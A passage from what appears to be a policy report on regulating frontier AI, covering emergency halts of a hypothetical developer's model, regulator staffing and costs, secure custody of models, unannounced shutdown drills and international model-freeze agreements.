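Under this provision, the duty officer, acting alone, could have cut Northlab's connection at 03:00 on day 47, but would have needed both signatures within 24 hours. If Northlab had challenged the halt that day, a court would have had to decide by day 54, six days before the planned release, whether to suspend it. Under the timetable in H.R. 9917, the Secretary could have waited until day 53 to respond, and the court would have had no deadline.

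### Staff, vaults and rehearsals

A duty officer has to be on shift at all hours. A week has 168 hours, so filling one such post takes about five people working 35 hours each, not counting holidays. Northlab's regulator would want at least a network engineer, a model tester and a lawyer on call, which means 15 people for these posts alone. Oldham's measure would let the commission pay above normal state salaries to attract such experts. It would also bar former commissioners from working for a frontier developer for five years, which protects their independence but may put off the best candidates. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) estimates the total cost at tens of millions of dollars a year, which fees and penalties from the companies would generally cover.

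A regulator that takes custody of dangerous models becomes a target. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. The regulator should therefore hold as few models as possible, in a building already secured for storing secrets. If that building belongs to an intelligence agency, it is even more important that a court controls access to the models.

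Rehearsals show whether a stop works before anyone needs it. American nuclear plants must rehearse their emergency response with state and local authorities every two years. An AI regulator could make an unannounced call to a developer at night, order it to shut down a test copy, and time how long the copy keeps responding to requests. A drill might reveal that the only engineer with the right password is on a plane, or that a hospital's backup system has never run for more than an hour.

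Cooperation with other countries needs practice too. Under the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, member countries keep a 24-hour contact point and can ask each other to preserve computer data for at least 60 days. This would only partly help with the foreign copy of Northlab's model. The Convention serves criminal investigations, so the regulator would need a prosecutor and a suspected offence, and preserving a file does not stop its owner from using it. Governments could agree to freeze a model for 72 hours at each other's request while a local judge examines the evidence. The judge is essential because a government could otherwise use the agreement to stall a foreign competitor. But to convince that judge, Northlab's regulator would have to tell another country what weapon the model can help to build.
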